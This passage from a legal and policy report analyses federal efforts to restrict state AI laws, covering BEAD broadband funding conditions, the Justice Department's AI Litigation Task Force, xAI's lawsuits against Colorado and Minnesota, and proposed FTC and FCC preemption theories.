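Two other subsections could stop a court from considering most of these arguments. Subsection (o) exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. That probably rules out the claim on Bullock's list that withholding the money would be "arbitrary and capricious", because that standard comes from the APA. Subsection (n) sends all challenges to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and requires that court to uphold NTIA's decision unless it finds corruption, fraud, bias or similar misconduct.

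States could reply that subsection (n) does not cover a decision beyond NTIA's powers, because such a decision is not "made under this section". McGrail warns that this argument is harder to make after *NRC v. Texas* (2025). In that case, the Supreme Court described claims that an agency exceeded its powers as narrow, and rejected one because Congress had provided another way to get judicial review. The states would answer that subsection (n) provides no real way to argue that NTIA exceeded its powers.

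Subsection (n) closely follows the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for setting aside an arbitrator's award, but omits the ground that the arbitrator exceeded their powers. The states can argue that they therefore have no other way to bring a claim of exceeded powers to court, and the administration can argue that Congress meant to exclude such claims.

Constitutional claims have a better chance, because courts are especially reluctant to read a statute as barring them. McGrail expects the statutory arguments to decide the case but accepts that the constitutional ones could matter more if subsection (n) blocks the rest. Notice would then be the states' most useful argument, because it lets them argue on constitutional grounds that Congress never clearly authorised the condition.

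The closest precedent concerns transport grants. In April 2025 the Transportation Department began requiring grant recipients to cooperate with federal immigration enforcement. A group of states sued in Rhode Island, and Chief Judge McConnell (2025) ruled for them on 4 November in *Memorandum and Order*. According to Bullock, he held that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily under the APA, and violated the Spending Clause. The statutory authority and Spending Clause grounds would be directly relevant to BEAD. McConnell had earlier found the condition coercive, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Transportation*, but that condition put all of a state's federal transport money at risk.

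McConnell let the states sue before they had signed any agreement containing the condition, because they already had to choose between accepting it and giving up billions of dollars. On that reasoning, states could challenge an NTIA notice as soon as it appeared. His ruling is less helpful to states on subsection (n). He rejected the department's argument that some of the claims belonged in appeals courts under particular transport statutes, because the condition applied to every grant and did not invoke those statutes. Trump's order, by contrast, cites subsections (e) and (f) of the BEAD statute, so NTIA could more easily argue that it had acted under that statute.

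The government appealed on 2 January 2026, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in July. A decision by the First Circuit, which hears appeals from Rhode Island, would not bind the Washington court that subsection (n) designates, but its reasoning could be influential. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning could be too. A divided panel there mostly upheld an injunction against new conditions on transport and housing grants to local governments because it found that the agencies had probably exceeded their authority, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Panel Largely Upholds Block On Feds' Grant Terms*.

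### Where the money stood in late 2026

The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March 2026. Accounts conflict on whether the department published it. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), a June Associated Press story published by ABC News, mentioned only the instruction to draw one up. Without a list, section 5(a) disqualifies no state. The AP found no sign that the White House had withheld money from any state over its AI laws.

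NTIA's policy notice on AI was due the same day. In March the agency also postponed its general guidance on spending the leftover money, saying it needed time to consider 188 written comments and three listening sessions. On 30 June NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that broadband and AI had a "symbiotic relationship", but that she had made "no final decision" on the AI notice, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). She promised the general guidance "this summer".

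On 3 September NTIA announced that some of the $21 billion would pay for connecting homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. Roll Call's account of the announcement mentions no AI condition. NTIA left other uses of the money to later guidance, and said the next day that this guidance was not coming right away (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). The delay was holding up money for states with no AI laws too. At the end of the month six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, pressed the administration to release the guidance (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

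Bullock expected section 5 to affect state legislation more than any other part of the order, mostly in Republican states that could not easily give up the money. He thought that even the prospect of a long delay might discourage some of them. So far there is little sign of this nationally. The AP reported that legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Those totals do not rule out an effect in a few poorer states.

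California is already disputing BEAD conditions that affect its net neutrality law, which bars internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. In early November it accepted $1.4 billion to build networks but said it still wanted to enforce the law. Consumer advocates had urged the state to refuse the money because they feared the conditions would effectively nullify the law (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). If the dispute reaches court, it could be the first real test of how far NTIA can use BEAD against a state law in force. NTIA would have an easier case there than against AI laws, because net neutrality rules apply directly to the companies that sell broadband.

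## Challenging state AI laws through lawsuits and agency statements

The Justice Department cannot suspend a state AI law itself and must ask a court to find the law already invalid, either under the Constitution or because it conflicts with existing federal law. This works best where Congress has legislated. In 2012 the department persuaded the Supreme Court to block most of an Arizona statute on illegal immigration, but it could rely on detailed federal immigration laws, and there is very little comparable federal law on AI.

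The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 in a short memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The memo tells the group to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with Trump's policy of light national regulation. It lists three grounds: that the laws "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce", that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are "otherwise unlawful". The members come from the Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office and the department's senior offices, and they consult White House advisers about which laws to challenge. (The department formed another AI task force in November 2026, to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported.)

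The Task Force can choose to challenge a state law because it conflicts with the president's policy, but a court could not strike down the law for that reason. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that authority to bring lawsuits is no substitute for authority to make law. The Task Force therefore needs a good legal argument against each statute it challenges.

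### The dormant Commerce Clause argument

In September 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a major investor in AI companies, published the best-known argument that some state AI laws violate the dormant Commerce Clause. The firm contends that these laws burden the national market too heavily. According to Bullock, it says that proposals such as New York's RAISE Act are unlikely to deliver the large safety benefits claimed for the state's residents. He presumes that the firm's argument is behind the order's reference to interstate commerce.

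Its supporters rely mainly on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, and a company that packed its melons in California sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the company, saying that a law with only incidental effects on interstate commerce is valid unless the burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Arizona's only interest was protecting and promoting its growers.

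*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is much less helpful to them. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, including pigs raised in other states. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The Court still rejected the producers' challenge, holding that large effects outside a state do not by themselves invalidate its law. The Biden administration had supported the producers, so the federal government has already been on the losing side of one such case.

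Bullock reads *Ross* to mean that a state law will generally survive unless it deliberately favours local businesses over outsiders. Supporters of the commerce argument usually accept that the AI laws they dislike do not discriminate in this way. Bullock thinks the frontier safety laws would also survive *Pike*. The Court in *Pike* distinguished Arizona's packing rule from safety legislation, where it had long accepted local regulation. Whether the RAISE Act will make New Yorkers safer is a policy judgement, and Bullock doubts that any federal court would substitute its own for the New York legislature's.

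Bullock's reading of *Ross* is somewhat too strong. Six justices kept *Pike*'s balancing test for at least some laws that do not discriminate. The passage he quotes, about leaving such choices to "the people and their elected representatives", had only three votes. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because one of the five, Justice Barrett, did not think a court could weigh that burden against California's moral interest in how farmers treat pigs.

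The best case for the commerce argument starts with Chief Justice Roberts's separate opinion in *Ross*. He stressed that pork supply chains are so interconnected that farmers would have to change how they raised pigs even for pork sold outside California. AI developers can make a similar claim, because a company usually trains one model for the whole country. If one state's law forces it to retrain that model, users in every other state get the changed version too. A judge might also find it easier to weigh compliance costs against catastrophic risk than against the treatment of pigs, since compliance costs and catastrophic risk both involve harm to people and property.

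That argument could matter for a law that dictates how companies train models, but it is weak against California's SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A company can write one safety plan and use most of it in several states, and the cost is tiny compared with that of training a frontier model. Given how bad the harms could be, a court would struggle to call this burden "clearly excessive". Bullock is probably right about the frontier statutes, even though *Pike* challenges are more viable than he suggests.

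He conceded that courts would probably strike down a law that put heavy duties on out-of-state developers and exempted the state's own to give them an advantage, because the doctrine prohibits that kind of discrimination. He had not reviewed every state bill and thought the Task Force might well win a case or two. A discrimination claim against California's frontier law would be weak because many of the companies it regulates are Californian.

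The Harvard Law Review essay disputes the argument's assumption that online services cannot adapt to each state. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge struck down a New York law on sexual material online because publishers then had no practical way to tell which users were in New York, so complying meant changing what everyone saw. The essay contrasts this with *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring some pornography sites to check users' ages and noted how much the internet had changed. Companies can now locate users and switch features on or off by state, so commerce challenges will, according to the essay, depend on concrete evidence that compliance is infeasible or too costly.

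*Paxton* was a First Amendment case, so it supports this only by analogy. Location tools also solve only part of the problem, because they let a company show a notice only to users in Denver or turn off an image tool in Minnesota, but do not make it affordable to train a model differently for one state. The essay replies that existing state laws do not require uniform design choices nationwide. That seems right for disclosure laws, but xAI disputed it in its lawsuit against Colorado.

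### The Colorado case

Bullock expected "slim pickings" for the Task Force, partly because companies could already sue over burdensome state laws themselves. As far as he knew in November 2025, nobody had challenged the most notable ones. Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged one of them the next month, suing California over a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. A district judge declined to block the law during the case, and by April 2026 the dispute was before the Ninth Circuit, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

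On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over SB 24-205, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The law covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and education. It required companies that developed or used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex or age. The definition exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

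xAI's complaint (2026) accused Colorado of trying to build its own "preferred views" into AI systems. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) describes the company's four arguments. xAI argued that the law violated free speech by forcing it to retrain or constrain Grok, that key terms were too vague, and that the diversity exemption violated equal protection. Its commerce argument was that the law applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was, and that the possible cost of retraining models nationwide was clearly excessive under *Pike*. *Ross* makes the claim about out-of-state reach hard to win, but the retraining claim is close to the best version of the commerce argument.

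The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April but did not make that argument. Its complaint relied only on the Equal Protection Clause and, as Cooper and colleagues noted, did not mention effects on other states. The department's press statement did not mention the Task Force either. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quoted Harmeet Dhillon, head of the department's civil rights division, attacking laws that put "woke DEI ideology" into AI products.

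The department may have made this choice partly for procedural reasons. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as publicly important. The judge cited that right when he let the department join the case on the day it asked, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The department would have needed another basis to join a case about commerce alone.

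The department claimed that Colorado compelled discrimination. It argued that if a company could be liable because its hiring tool selected fewer people from one group, the company would adjust the tool until it selected people from each group at similar rates, which would mean favouring some applicants because of their race or sex. The department also claimed that the diversity exemption authorised deliberate discrimination without the strong justification that the Constitution requires.

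The compulsion claim is difficult to confine to AI. Federal employment law makes employers liable for some practices that have unequal effects, a rule Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. If such liability is unconstitutional whenever it pushes companies to consider race, the federal rule is in danger too. Justice Scalia raised this possibility in 2009, but the Supreme Court has not resolved it. Colorado could also have pointed to the word "unlawful" in its definition and argued that companies had no duty to erase every statistical gap. On the exemption, it could have answered that a state does not itself discriminate by leaving some private conduct outside a statute, though that is harder to defend when the statute names "diversity" as the reason.

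Even a complete victory on both claims would have affected only discrimination laws, not state rules on catastrophic risk, incident reports or deepfakes. The department used the "otherwise unlawful" ground in its memo to make an argument that fit Colorado unusually well, and it would need other arguments for California, New York and Illinois.

No judge ruled on any of this. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Chung approved a pause that xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had requested. Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The pause also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. xAI must request the injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Cooper and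 colleagues described the pause as protecting xAI, but the text does not limit it to xAI, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) described it as stopping enforcement generally.

Colorado then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which legislators introduced on 1 May and Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*, the new law removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the detailed impact assessments. Companies must still tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome, and offer human review. Developers must also give business customers technical documentation.

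It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuit caused. Polis had criticised the 2024 law, which never took effect, and had supported federal preemption to get rid of it. The legislature had already delayed the law once, and the replacement followed recommendations from a working group Polis convened in autumn 2025. The suit and the June deadline probably added pressure.

The replacement may have ended much of the case. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that opposes federal preemption, wrote in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that some or all of the claims might now be moot, meaning the court would have nothing left to decide on them. The department's claims look especially likely to be moot because both challenged the anti-discrimination rules that Colorado repealed. xAI could still amend its complaint to argue that the new notices compel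 speech or burden commerce.

The case remains open, but as of mid-November the only docket activity since April was a lawyer's withdrawal. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Colorado's rules were still an interim draft at a public hearing on 26 October. xAI's 28 days had therefore not begun. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the pause will prevent Weiser from enforcing it unless the court changes the order. Federal lawyers helped obtain the pause without proving that any part of either statute was unlawful.

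### The Minnesota case

A Minnesota law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, arguing that the law restricts free speech too broadly. The law took effect on 1 August, and a court later blocked it.

On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views on a case without becoming a party. Constantin (2026) reported in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* that the department took no position on whether to block the law. The department argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. However, going further than federal law does not make a state law invalid unless Congress meant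 the federal rule to be a maximum or the state law obstructs the federal rule's purpose.

On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He wrote that the balance of interests weighed "heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free speech claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

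xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It offers no guidance on other state laws, and nothing suggests that the department's filing influenced it. Still, it shows how quickly a court can stop a state from enforcing an AI law when a company has a plausible constitutional claim. The department itself does not appear to have started a suit of its own against any state AI law by late November.

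### The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement

The administration's other approach is to have agencies declare that federal law already preempts state AI laws. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on such a policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the statement would describe a law like Colorado's 2024 act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

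The theory starts from the FTC Act's ban on deceptive business practices. Trump's order claims that Colorado's law could force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups. If selling a model that gives false results deceives customers, Colorado requires something federal law forbids, and federal law overrides the state law.

Bullock had not seen anyone use the FTC Act this way before. Under President Biden, the FTC suggested nearly the opposite, that selling or using racially biased algorithms could itself be unfair or deceptive, although it did not claim that this preempted any state law. A conflict between the Act and state law is also hard to find. A company that adjusts a hiring tool to reduce unequal effects can avoid deceiving its customers by telling them about the change. A score that ranks job applicants is usually a prediction or a judgement,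 so changing how a tool calculates it does not necessarily make it false.

EPIC objected on 31 July that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That is probably too broad if it covers the FTC's regulations, but it is a good objection to a policy statement. If the FTC Act conflicts with a state law, a court can rule that it does without the statement. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no deference to the Food and Drug Administration's announcement that its rules preempted state lawsuits over drug labels. Courts would probably not defer to the FTC's view either, though companies could still quote it in court, and Bullock expects them to.

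Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law named in the FTC's proposal by the time the agency voted. Other states also prohibit algorithmic discrimination, so the theory could still come up there. Broadband Breakfast still called the statement "proposed" on 29 November.

### The Federal Communications Commission

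The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has an even weaker claim. Before Trump told the FCC to consider a disclosure standard, its chairman, Brendan Carr, had said the agency was looking at whether the Communications Act gave it power over state AI laws. The Act lets the FCC preempt some state laws on "telecommunications services" and "information services", but Bullock writes that court precedents place AI systems in neither category.

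People who disagree about whether preemption is good policy agree that the Communications Act can't be stretched to preempt state AI laws. Bullock cites a paper by Lawrence Spiwak, who firmly supports preempting those laws but called the attempt to do it through the Act "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, reached essentially the same conclusion.

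The FCC could argue that a chatbot is an information service, because the Act defines that term broadly enough to include generating and processing information over a network. But winning that point might not help the agency. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality laws, because it had given up the authority to do so when it classified broadband as an information service. The FCC has never claimed significant authority over AI development.

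Bullock suggests a narrower reading of the order, in which the FCC would only draft a disclosure standard for Congress to enact. That would avoid the problem of the FCC's authority, but the standard would not preempt any state law until Congress passed it.
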